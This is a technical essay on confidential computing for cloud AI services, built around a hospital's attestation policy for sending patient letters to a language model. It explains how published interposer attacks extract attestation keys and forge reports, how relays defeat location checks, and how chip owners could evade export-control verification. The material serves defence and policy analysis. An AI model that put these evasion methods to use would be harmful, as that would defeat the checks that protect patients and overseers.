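A public log is meant to expose such special versions. The provider enters the measurement of every release in a list that it can add to but not delete from, and customers' software sends data only to VMs whose measurements are on the list. To use a special version, the provider would have to enter its measurement where researchers and competitors could see it. Wilde and colleagues mention one such proposal, a "Code Transparency Service" by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, which tracks the origin of code and makes developers answerable for the programs they release.

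A log does not stop a bad release. An unexplained entry helps only if somebody notices it and can get the code behind it. Customers also need to be sure they all see the same log, so independent parties should keep copies and compare them.

When the provider fixes a bug, the measurement changes, and the hospital's verifier rejects the new version until somebody adds its value to the list. If the hospital waits for a thorough review, it has to keep using the faulty version or go without summaries. It also has to remove the old value afterwards, or the operator could restart the old version and exploit the bug. A developer in the interviews said that outsiders need the source code of a fix to check it, but publishing the code immediately shows attackers what the fault was before everyone has installed the fix.

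A verifier can avoid this work by accepting a signature instead of a measurement. Intel's SGX reports include a hash of the developer's signing key, so a verifier can approve any code that developer has signed. The verifier then accepts updates without delay, but it also accepts any version the developer is compelled to sign. A hospital worried about compelled access would therefore be relying on the provider's promise again.

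Intel controls firmware updates, which follow their own cycle. When a vulnerability requires it, Intel starts what its *Platform Security Guidance* calls a Trusted Computing Base Recovery. It releases new components, operators install them, and verifiers can then see from the attestation report whether a machine has them. Once the servicing lifetime Intel sets for a chip ends, Intel stops assessing the chip for vulnerabilities, and from the next recovery onwards the chip no longer gets a positive result.

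### The hospital's acceptance policy

A policy for the patient letters could be this short:

1. The signature is valid, and its certificates lead to Intel and have not been revoked.
2. REPORTDATA contains the hash of our nonce and the public key for which we are about to encrypt.
3. Debug mode is off.
4. The machine has the fixes for every Intel security advisory more than 30 days old.
5. MRSEAM, MRTD and all four RTMR values match a release on our list.

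Suppose first that the provider alters its logging program so that it copies each letter to an outside disk. If the altered program is part of what the VM measures at start-up, an RTMR value changes, line 5 fails and the hospital sends no key. The check prevents the breach before any letter leaves the hospital. It would miss the change if the VM loaded the logging program later without measuring it, if an unmeasured settings file could switch the copying on, or if the hospital had already put the new release on its list because the provider recommended it.

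Suppose next that the program is unchanged but the operator has not updated the processor's firmware for three months, and an Intel advisory from that period applies. Intel's verification library reports that the machine is out of date and leaves the decision to the hospital, whereas it treats results such as a revoked certificate or an invalid signature as final. Line 4 rejects the machine, though it would have accepted one that was only a week behind. Intel describes how customers can set such grace periods themselves. Intel's strictest rule has no grace period, which is safer, but every recovery may then interrupt the hospital's service until the operator installs the update.

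The hospital can carelessly undermine line 4 by using outdated reference data. The verifier's reference data from Intel expires 30 days after download, but expired data does not by itself make the library return an error. The library also relies on its caller for the current date. If the hospital ignores the separate expiry flag, it could check today's machine against last year's list of known vulnerabilities and conclude that the machine is up to date.

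Finally, suppose the operator runs the approved program, with current firmware, on a TDX machine in Virginia instead of Frankfurt. All five lines pass, because the same program produces the same measurements and none of the 584 bytes records a location. The hospital would have proof of which software is running but no sign that the provider had broken its promise to run it in Frankfurt.

### Who runs the verifier

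The checks are mechanical, and under Intel's guide, any party may perform them and decide what to check. The hospital's choice of verifier matters because the hospital will act on the result without seeing how the verifier reached it.

An operator that runs the verifier is checking its own machines. Microsoft's cloud offers such a verifier, which Eisoldt and colleagues examined in early 2025. It runs inside a TEE and can prove its own identity, but its code was closed, so customers could compare its measurement only with a value from Microsoft. Customers could use another verifier, but Microsoft's software inside the VM requested the hardware report only once, at start-up, and stored it, so they could not include their own nonce. An operator's verifier can still catch a rogue employee or a badly configured machine, but it does not protect against the operator's management or a state that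 gives the operator orders.

Replacing the verifier would not have solved this problem, because the operators also controlled the reference values. Google's firmware was closed too, so its customers had to rely on Google for the correct measurement. Amazon published firmware that customers could rebuild, but its reports covered only the firmware, and its tools modified the operating system before launch. Eisoldt and colleagues concluded that customers had to trust the operator in all five products they studied. This was awkward for German health care, where the certification body gematik requires TEEs for electronic patient records and wants infrastructure providers to be technically unable to access the keys. The finding may be out of date for Microsoft, which was then developing OpenHCL, an open-source replacement for its layer. Rezabek and colleagues already describe the closed version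 in the past tense.

The chip maker is a more natural choice, because the hospital already has to trust Intel's keys. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, returns a token that lists, among other things, which of the customer's policies the report matched and which it did not. For firmware, Intel suggests a policy that checks the patch status, then the patch date, then outstanding security advisories. Intel's service gives the hospital expertise on the hardware, but Intel does not know whether the provider's summarising program can be trusted, so the hospital must still find the accepted values for line 5 elsewhere. Intel could already forge a report. As verifier, it could also issue a false verdict on a genuine one, and it would learn when its customers check their machines.

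If the hospital runs the verifier itself, nobody can falsify the verdict in transit. Birkholz and colleagues note that a relying party and a verifier on the same machine need no protocol between them. The hospital still relies on Intel as the root of trust and for data about vulnerable firmware, and it has to maintain its own software, clock and list of releases. Few hospitals have staff who can read the source code of a model server, so the hospital would probably copy the accepted values from the provider's website. It would then do the cryptographic checks itself but rely on the provider's judgement of the software.

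An independent party, such as a security firm or an association of hospitals, could make that judgement for many customers. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people could rebuild the software and publish verified values for everyone else. Customers would have to trust these people's competence, honesty and independence from the provider, which might be paying them. If the reviewer also runs the verifier, the hospital can first require the verifier to attest its own software, as the RFC describes. This shows only which program the reviewer runs, not whether the reviewer's list is right.

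The hospital can share the checking with an outside reviewer. Running Intel's library on its own computers is a modest task. It can take the accepted values from the reviewer and compare them with a public log. An operator or authority that wanted the letters would then have to mislead the reviewer as well as the provider's customers, or attack the hardware. Every arrangement still depends on Intel, because each starts from Intel's signature. Data protection authorities have begun to answer the separate question of how much the choice of verifier counts in law.

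### Why patients do not see the report

When a patient or doctor opens a website, the browser checks a certificate for the site's name. The IETF draft *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check provides no assurance about the software behind the name. The standard web connection has no agreed place for an attestation report, so users need special software to check one. The IETF has set up a working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, to deal with this.

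Even with a better protocol, most people could not judge the attestation report they receive, because it consists of numbers that are meaningless without a list of accepted values. A patient with the expertise to read the report could learn which program ran but, according to Rezabek and colleagues, not which operator hosts the service. Providers also have a reason not to show reports to everyone, because a report reveals which firmware a machine runs, which helps attackers target it.

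In the hospital's case, its computer connects to the VM, receives the report or the verdict, and sends the letter without the patient taking part. Technical assurance reaches only the hospital, so the patient depends on the hospital's legal duties as controller. A patient who wants to know whether anyone checked the machine has to ask the hospital.

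## Attacks by whoever holds the machine or its signing keys

The hospital's five checks all rely on a report signed by a processor that the operator owns, in a building that isn't the hospital's. The operator's technicians can open the case, change parts and restart the machine, and its administrators control the hypervisor. A burglar who steals a server loses the keys to its memory when the power is cut, whereas the operator has access to the machine while it is running with the letters in it.

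Chip makers do not promise to protect customers from an operator that tampers with the hardware. AMD's (2020) white paper on SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor, start-up firmware, device drivers and all other VMs as potentially malicious, and AMD's own hardware as fully trusted. The design resists a thief who removes memory chips and analyses them later. Interfering with the memory while the VM is running is out of scope because, according to the white paper, such attacks are very complex and require a great deal of local access and resources. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, states that the design trusts whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically. In a cloud service the host is the operator, the party that confidential computing is supposed to protect the customer from.

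### Four attacks on the memory

Researchers have since shown that these attacks are neither very complex nor expensive. Four published attacks, three from 2025 and one from September 2026, use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the hypervisor or operating system, which an operator already has. In the table, DDR4 is the older generation of server memory and DDR5 is the current one.

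| Attack | Chips | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | under $50 | Access to protected memory, which they could also corrupt |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | under $1,000 | The key that signs a machine's attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM |
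| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, the memory of a running VM, and false measurements in valid reports |

Earlier work had put the cost of watching a server's memory traffic at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes doing it with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, includes an account in which the same attack takes three minutes. Battering RAM requires only limited physical access to the motherboard, according to the announcement by KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.

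TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it also defeated the check on the GPU. Chuang and colleagues took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They then presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. This let them run a web interface for a language model that passed attestation with no hardware protection. They did not need to break the GPU's own protections. A customer who checks both reports, as the hospital does, learns that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, but not whether that GPU is processing the letters.

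*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack on Intel's current machines. The researchers built a device that makes the memory silently ignore some of the processor's writes, so the processor carries on with old data. They used it to switch another customer's running VM into debug mode, copy its memory unencrypted and put everything back. The VM did not detect the attack, and its attestation status did not change. Line 3 of the hospital's policy, which requires debug mode to be off, would have passed both before and after the attack.

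The researchers also started a VM containing a back door and replaced its launch measurement with that of an approved program. The TDX module then issued a valid report for it. Line 5 of the policy also compares the four registers that record later stages, but software inside the VM makes those entries, so a rogue VM could probably reproduce them. An optional, stronger TDX setting prevents an attacker from copying a victim's memory but does not prevent the false measurement. The researchers showed they could interfere with protected VMs on AMD machines, but they claim to have forged reports only on Intel machines.

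A malicious hypervisor may not need any device. *Mior* (2026) describes software that reads AMD confidential VMs or forges their reports. *OTRO* (2026) describes an attack on Intel TDX that recovered users' prompts with over 90% similarity while the memory stayed encrypted.

### What the chip makers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice issued the day the research was published, states that the research does not change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. It lists the affected processors as third-generation Xeon server chips for WireTap and Battering RAM, and fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 chips for TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel's advice on WireTap was to run servers in physically secure places.

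AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), on Battering RAM, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), on TEE.fail, that it planned no mitigations because its published threat model excludes such attacks. None of these notices discusses NVIDIA's GPUs, although the TEE.fail researchers had passed the company's attestation without using NVIDIA's protections.

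The attacks described as "out of scope" also cannot be fixed on machines already in use. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier chips for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server design protects up to a terabyte. The servers also cannot confirm that a value from memory is the latest one, which is the gap behind DDRop. Large language models need a lot of memory, and the compromises that made confidential computing practical for them also opened it to these attacks. Intel told the researchers that no update to the processor's internal instructions, or microcode, can alter the encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes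 that a repair needs new hardware.

Chip makers sometimes fix attacks that their threat models exclude. In December 2025 AMD released firmware against a physical attack on its security processor, the small separate processor that signs attestation reports, while maintaining that the attack fell outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls these fixes "defense-in-depth". After an earlier attack, BadRAM, AMD added a start-up check for memory modules that misreport their size, and its attestation reports now show whether the check was completed. Battering RAM evades this check because its interposer behaves normally at start-up and starts the attack only later.

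The *AMD SEV-SNP* primer argues that the recent attacks confirm that AMD was right to exclude physical tampering from its guarantees. That is a fair defence of AMD, but it does not help a provider who has promised the hospital that nobody outside will be able to read the letters, because that promise goes beyond what AMD guarantees.

### When the signing key leaves the chip

Reading a machine's memory exposes the data on it. Stealing its attestation key has wider effects, because remote customers rely on that key to recognise genuine hardware.

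A thief with the key can write a report on any computer. The report can contain the nonce the hospital has just sent, the approved measurements, debug mode set to off and the thief's own public key. The hospital's verifier finds a valid signature and certificates that lead to Intel. All five lines pass, and the hospital encrypts its data key for the thief. The hospital still receives its summaries, so it has no sign that the proof has failed. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes the reports forged with WireTap as valid and indistinguishable.

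The thief also does not need to tamper with the machine that would normally handle the letters. A key taken from one genuine machine, bought second-hand and opened on a workbench, can sign false reports from many others. The thief then has to get the hospital's letters sent to the wrong computer, which is easy for an operator because it decides where each connection goes.

AMD limits the value of a stolen key by tying it to the firmware version. Each processor contains a root secret from the factory. In outline, the secret for version *v* of a firmware layer, numbered from 0 to 255, is

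secret(v) = the root secret, hashed 255 − v times

Version 8 therefore gets a secret that the processor has hashed 247 times, and version 9 gets one hashed 246 times. Hashing the version 9 secret once more gives the version 8 secret, but nobody can reverse a hash to get from 8 to 9. Someone who breaks into old firmware can forge reports only for that version and earlier ones, so a verifier that requires the new version rejects them.

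Attestation depends on the root secret staying inside the chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, without physical tampering. With the secret, they could sign reports for every firmware version, including ones AMD has yet to release. A firmware update cannot fix this, because anyone who has the secret can calculate the new key too.

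AMD replied in April 2026 that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", since the attack begins with a flaw that was already public. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that the first step is impossible on firmware that includes a fix from 2021. This is a good answer for an owner protecting its own machine, but a poor one for a customer who distrusts the owner, because Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can put old firmware back. The operator could do that before the customer arrives, take the secret, and reinstall the current version. A report from a Milan machine therefore gives much weaker assurance against its operator than AMD intended, and a cautious customer could refuse to use that generation.

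### Revoking a key and updating a machine

If the chip maker learns that somebody has stolen a particular key, it can revoke the key's certificate by adding it to a published list. Verifiers that download the list then reject every report signed with that key. Discovering the theft takes longer, because researchers tell the chip maker what they have taken but an operator or a government would not, and the forged reports give the customer no reason to complain. A false report could keep passing until someone examines the machine or catches the thief. Even after revocation, the hospital has to refresh its copy of the list, and letters it has already sent remain exposed.

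When a firmware flaw makes an attack possible, the remedy is an update, and customers can check the attestation report to see whether it has been installed. Two recent cases show roughly how long this takes.

On 25 September 2024, Google researchers reported a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025). AMD had a fix on 17 December, and the public learned of the flaw on 3 February 2025, more than four months after Google reported it. Operators had to update and restart their machines. AMD said a confidential VM could then confirm the fix through its attestation report.

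*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in TDX itself, one of which let the hypervisor take over a protected VM completely. Intel supplied corrected software between September and December 2025 and scheduled disclosure for 10 February 2026. It planned to start the Trusted Computing Base Recovery, which lets verifiers detect the update, only after disclosure. Line 4 of the hospital's policy gives operators 30 days after an advisory to update, so the policy could not have rejected an unpatched machine before the middle of March.

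Secrecy during these months protects machines that still lack the fix if the operator is trustworthy. A hostile operator, however, receives the corrected software first and can study what changed before its customers know there is anything to check.

Neither remedy prevents the interposer attacks. TEE.fail extracted keys from fully updated machines, and an attacker can extract a replacement key issued after revocation in the same way. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this type to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They suggest that customers accept only processors known to be in secure buildings, which requires a way to prove where a machine is.

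### Whether a compelled operator is a physical attacker

The attacks suggest an argument against relying on TEEs to prevent compelled access. The hardware's guarantee does not cover attacks by whoever physically controls the machine, and the operator has that control. A state can give the operator orders, so it may obtain through the operator what the hardware was supposed to keep from both of them.

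The early steps are documented, since AMD and Intel have published the exclusion and researchers have published working attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues include access compelled by law enforcement among the ways an attacker could reach a server, alongside dishonest technicians and tampering during delivery. But they list these as possibilities, and their demonstration is a research result. No order telling a cloud operator to fit such a device is publicly known, but intelligence orders are generally secret, so this is weak evidence that none exists. It remains an inference that a government could and would make such a demand.

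One reply is that the attack has to be carried out on each machine separately. Reading the memory of a thousand servers would take at least a thousand interposers and a thousand visits to the racks. At DDRop's price the interposers would cost $159,000, which would hardly deter a state, but the labour and the number of people involved might. This is a good reply to worries about bulk surveillance, but a weaker one for a single target, because the operator chooses which machine handles the hospital's letters and can prepare just that one. Forging reports with a stolen key does not require a visit to every machine.

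The operator also risks discovery, but much of that risk is within its own organisation. Someone must authorise the technician, cameras record the visit, and an engineer may wonder about the strange board. *TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres resist these attacks better, since an attacker without access cannot install anything. Guards are a serious obstacle to a rogue employee or a foreign agent. But if the operator itself is ordered to carry out the attack, possibly under a duty of secrecy, the guards work for the attacker. The customer has little chance of noticing, because DDRop runs at normal speed and needs only software once installed. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down.

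Timing protects the customer more than either of these. An ordinary order for stored files can reach back years. An interposer must be in place while the VM processes the letter, and normally a technician must switch the machine off to fit it, which destroys the VM and its keys. If the provider keeps its promise to delete, an authority that becomes interested in a patient in June cannot recover a letter from May, though it can still prepare a machine and wait for the next letter. With confidential computing, the authority therefore has to plan an operation in advance instead of requesting records later, which considerably helps people it becomes interested in only afterwards.

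The law may also limit what an authority can demand. Because the CLOUD Act reaches only data that a provider controls, an operator that hands over ciphertext could argue that it has produced everything it has. Section 702 may offer less protection, because it obliges providers to supply assistance as well as information. A secret court might decide, without the public hearing of it, whether assistance includes sabotaging the provider's own server. An operator that holds only ciphertext would still have a better argument for resisting than one that holds the letters unencrypted.

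These replies do not refute the argument, but they limit it to targeted access that an authority prepares in advance. A hospital summarising letters about hip operations has little to fear from such access, but one that treats ministers or foreign dissidents should not assume that the hardware would stop a government with power over the operator.

### Ordering the chip maker

Every attestation report relies on the chip maker as its root of trust. In theory, a government could also order Intel or AMD to certify a key that the government holds, or to sign firmware that leaks data. The false certificate would be technically valid, so no check on the hospital's list could expose it.

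All of this is inference. No order of this kind to a chip maker is publicly known, and it is unclear whether existing law would support one. In the closest well-known dispute, a US court in 2016 ordered Apple to write software that would help investigators unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone by other means, so the courts never settled how far a manufacturer must go in helping to defeat its own product's security.

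The chip maker also does not have the letters. A false certificate helps only someone who can get the hospital's data onto a machine it covers, and the operator is best placed to do that. A government that wants to do this secretly therefore needs both companies to cooperate and keep quiet, which the Swiss NCSC thought extremely difficult. Discovery would damage the chip maker's business with every confidential computing customer, so the maker has strong reasons to resist. But Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the largest cloud operators are all American, so the same government can give orders to both the chip maker and the operator.

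Using a European operator would remove the US government's easiest way to reach the machine. The chip would still be American, but an agency with a false certificate would then have to redirect the hospital's connection in the network. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden suggests that current protocols defend poorly against redirection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from redirecting the customer to a compromised machine. The weakness affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. Better protocols could prevent redirection, but the hospital would still have to trust the American company that certifies the chip.

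## Proving where a machine stands

An attestation report identifies the software a machine runs but not the machine's location. The hospital's five checks therefore cannot detect a provider that runs the approved program in Virginia instead of Frankfurt.

A TDX report identifies the processor, because the Intel certificate behind its signature contains a number unique to each chip, the Protected Platform Identifier. But Intel does not certify the chip's address, so the hospital needs a statement from somebody who knows where the chip is, or a way to measure the distance itself.

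### Genuine answers from the wrong place

Both approaches have to cope with relay attacks. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) traces these to a chess puzzle that Conway described in 1976. A little girl plays by post against two grandmasters and relays each one's moves to the other. She is certain to win one game or draw both, and each grandmaster thinks the moves are hers. An attacker can likewise forward a verifier's question to a genuine device far away and return its answer, so that the device seems to be close by.

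Suppose the hospital sends its nonce to an address in Frankfurt. A small computer there forwards it to a TDX machine in Virginia, which returns a genuine report. The hospital then encrypts its data key for the VM that produced the report. The small computer cannot read the letters because it lacks the VM's private key, but the VM decrypts them in Virginia.

Also asking for a signed statement of the machine's location does not solve this on its own. Rezabek and colleagues describe a "mix-and-match" attack in which the attacker runs the confidential VM on its own machine but gets the location statement from a legitimate machine in a proper data centre. Both signatures are genuine, but they wrongly appear to describe the same machine.

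Some designs can detect that evidence came from a different machine than the one the customer is connected to. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses two protected programs, one that communicates with the customer and one that helps prepare the attestation evidence. Each derives a key from the processor it runs on. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. If the evidence came from another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. Successful decryption shows that the two programs share a processor, but not where that processor is.

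### Two signatures for one machine

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), designed by Rezabek and colleagues, requires the chip maker and the cloud provider to vouch for the same machine. Intel vouches for the confidential VM as before. The provider vouches for the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records and signs measurements of the software the host starts. The provider issues a certificate for each TPM in its own data centres. The strict version of DCEA works in four steps.

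1. When the host starts, a feature of Intel's processors measures the hypervisor and the software around it. The TPM keeps the results in registers.
2. Software on the host acts as a virtual TPM for the confidential VM. It creates a signing key that works only while the registers hold the approved values, so an operator that starts a modified hypervisor loses the use of the key.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its Intel report. The physical TPM signs a hash of the same key, which links Intel's evidence to the provider's.
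4. The customer's verifier checks the nonce, both chains of certificates and the hash. It also checks that the start-up measurements in Intel's report agree with those in the virtual TPM.

The design covers six attacks by someone who controls all the host's software: relaying requests to an honest machine, forging a TPM signature, hiding a mismatch between the two sets of measurements, intercepting messages between the VM and the TPM, substituting another machine's identity or key, and running a doctored virtual TPM. The researchers prove in a formal model that if a verifier accepts the combined evidence, both parts came from one physical machine, as long as nobody has tampered with the hardware. The verifier also needs the certificate for the individual TPM and the unique chip number in Intel's evidence, because matching measurements alone don't prove that both parts came from the same machine.

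Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of the five clouds they examined that offered all the necessary parts. Over 500 runs, the check took roughly 0.6 seconds in all: about 0.3 seconds for a signature from the virtual TPM, 0.05 for an Intel report and 0.2 for the comparison. A physical TPM needed 0.55 seconds for its signature alone. A hospital that checks the machine once and then sends a batch of letters would hardly notice the delay.

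DCEA's guarantees depend on the provider guarding its buildings, not tampering with its machines, and issuing truthful certificates. Rezabek and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a provider would lose more reputation and revenue from physically attacking its own machines than it could gain. They concede that the guarantee is weaker in the ordinary case, where the provider also runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, because the link between the two signatures then depends on the provider's integrity.

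The hospital still has to trust the provider about location. The virtual TPM's certificates often include the cloud region, but the provider writes that entry. If the provider moved a server out of Frankfurt, the TPM and the processor would move together, and all four steps would still succeed with the old certificate. DCEA does help when the AI company and the operator are different firms. An AI company that claimed to rent machines from Google but ran them in its own basement could not produce Google's certificate. And a false certificate from the operator would at least be signed evidence about a particular machine, which is more useful in a lawsuit than a sentence on a website.

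Other ways of getting the owner's signature add less overhead. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the chip's number, and the verifier checks that number against the one in the chip maker's evidence. This adds about 5 milliseconds. It also exposes reports signed with a key stolen from a machine on a workbench, because Intel's certificate ties that key to a chip the organisation has not certified. Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers. Rezabek and colleagues object that ownership certificates do not cover the software underneath the VM, so an insider could run a modified hypervisor on a properly certified machine. *TEE Anchor* points out that TPMs also have weaknesses, some of which an attacker can exploit remotely.

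In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several independent organisations vouch for machines' locations in a shared, append-only register that links chip numbers to places. *TEE Anchor* reports that registration involves steps such as a visit by a member or a tamper-evident radio tag, and that a majority must approve each entry. An operator would have to deceive or recruit the witnesses to get a false entry. However, registration is too laborious for machines that a cloud provider replaces by the thousand, and a visit establishes only where a machine was that day.

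### Measuring distance by delay

The hospital can check part of the provider's claim without anyone's signature, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a verifier sends a question and receives the answer after *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled there and back in that time, so

distance ≤ 100 km × *t*

Engineers call this distance bounding. The hospital would use a landmark, a server it trusts at a known address in Frankfurt. A reply from Zurich, about 300 kilometres away, takes at least 3 milliseconds, so only a faster reply rules Zurich out. Whether the machine is in Frankfurt or Zurich matters legally because Switzerland is a third country, though one with an adequacy decision. The table applies the rule to several reply times.

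| Reply reaches the Frankfurt landmark after | Machine is at most | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km away | Strasbourg, Zurich, Virginia |
| 2.5 ms | 250 km away | Zurich, Virginia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km away | Virginia |
| 51 ms (1 ms of travel, 50 ms to sign an Intel report) | 5,100 km away | Virginia |
| 551 ms (1 ms of travel, 550 ms for a TPM signature) | 55,100 km away | nothing |

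The last two rows use the signing times that Rezabek and colleagues measured. Every millisecond spent signing loosens the bound by 100 kilometres, because the verifier cannot separate signing time from travel time. With a TPM signature, the bound exceeds any distance on Earth. Subtracting the usual signing time would be unsafe, because an operator with a faster machine could put it farther away and still reply in the same time.

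The remedy is to finish the signing before the timing starts. The VM agrees on a secret with the hospital and ties it to the attestation report, which the hospital checks with no time limit. The landmark then sends a random number, and the VM returns a short code based on the number and the secret, which takes microseconds to compute. If the VM is in Virginia, a relay computer in Frankfurt cannot produce the code itself unless somebody has copied the secret out of the VM, for instance with an interposer. The hospital could then add a sixth line to its policy, requiring the VM to answer a fresh challenge from the hospital's Frankfurt server in under 2 milliseconds.

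The 2-millisecond limit allows for an operator determined to cheat. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a private microwave link would raise the bound to about 150 kilometres per millisecond of round trip. A reply from Zurich could then arrive in just over 2 milliseconds. Ordinary internet routes are longer than a straight line, so machines look farther away than they are and the landmark has to be close. From Hamburg, about 390 kilometres away, a reply from Frankfurt would take about 4 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight fibre.

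A quick reply can prove that a machine is near, but a slow one can't prove that it is far away, because the operator can delay any reply. A machine in Frankfurt that waits 65 milliseconds before replying looks the same as one in Virginia. Timing therefore can't directly confirm that a machine is outside the United States. Instead, the machine has to show that it is close to a landmark in Europe. If it replies slowly or not at all, the hospital learns nothing about where the machine is, and the hospital should withhold its key.

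Delay also cannot identify a building. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) notes that distance identifies a device only if no other device is within range, and that signing times vary too much for strict distance-bounding protocols, which tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. The timing objection matters less when the question is whether a machine is in Frankfurt or Zurich, because those protocols are for much shorter distances and need special radio hardware. The identity objection still applies, because the area within 100 kilometres of Frankfurt contains guarded data centres and also any workshop where somebody might fit an interposer. Delay therefore complements the provider's certificate. The certificate names the building, and a fast reply limits how far away the machine can be if the certificate is false.

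Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used network delay to estimate where rented GPUs were. They first timed signals from a rented machine to 30 public servers. The tightest bound was 3,168 kilometres, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine that the provider placed in Sofia. They then measured in the opposite direction, from 169 volunteer-run probes around the world to a machine with an NVIDIA B200. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 kilometres of it. All the probes together placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the advertised data centre and excluded all 11 false locations the researchers tested. Results are worse where reference points are sparser, and the researchers could place an older GPU only to within 270 kilometres.

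One of the 169 probes reported a reply in under a millisecond, though its registered address was much too far from the machine for that. The address was probably wrong, and the researchers discarded the result. A verifier that relied on this probe alone would have drawn a false conclusion, so a verifier needs to know its probes' positions as reliably as it hopes to learn the machine's.

Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a relay could defeat the network test, and add a fingerprint of the GPU, a pattern of tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. They argue that a substitute GPU could not reproduce the pattern. But in their experiment, the probes timed an ordinary network connection to the rented machine, whereas a fingerprint takes seconds to measure. A computer in the right city could have answered the probes while the GPU produced its fingerprint elsewhere, and storing both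 results in one certificate does not rule this out.

### Location checks on AI chips

Most of the money and political attention for location checks comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and wants to know whether chips sold to other countries stay there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same basic scheme as above, in which chips answer challenges from several landmark servers and the servers estimate the chips' location from the delays. It warns that network measurements alone are not sufficient.

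Inspectors can also visit, but they can be fooled by dummy servers, which cannot answer a cryptographic challenge. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts the US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

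Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay checks would cost less than $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Developers have built a rough prototype for NVIDIA's H100. An operator could evade the check by routing replies along a detour to hide a chip's location, or by taking over a landmark. If the check assumes typical internet speeds, an operator could also use fast private lines to make a chip look closer than it is. The check does not work while a chip is in a box or a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using delay checks first and sending inspectors where something looks wrong. They also propose that officials ask owners to send back a randomly chosen chip within 24 to 48 hours, a deadline that a chip smuggled abroad would probably miss.

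The chip's secret key is another weak point, because an owner could extract it, move the chip and leave a decoy to answer in its place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead. Their program makes the parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies by chip. The server chooses a new random seed for each check, so an owner cannot replay an old answer. In tests on 24 H200s, a single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs always did.

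A run takes 2.9 seconds, which creates the same problem as signing times but on a larger scale. An owner who sped the program up by 1% would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the chip 2,900 kilometres away. Tee and Happel recognise that overclocking could give an owner such a margin. They have not shown that the fingerprint survives transport, restarts or temperature changes, and 24 chips is a small sample.

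In December 2025, NVIDIA announced software with some of these functions, as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). NVIDIA's launch post concentrates on power, temperature and faults. It also describes daily firmware checks and a view of GPUs by the zone in which the customer enrolled them, but does not mention measuring communication delay.

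Fleet Intelligence helps an owner track its own machines, but it is poor evidence for anyone who distrusts the owner, because the owner decides whether to install it. Its firmware checks also cover only the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. The H200, which the United States still allows into China case by case, belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the service cannot cryptographically confirm the identity of one of the chips most central to the export rules.

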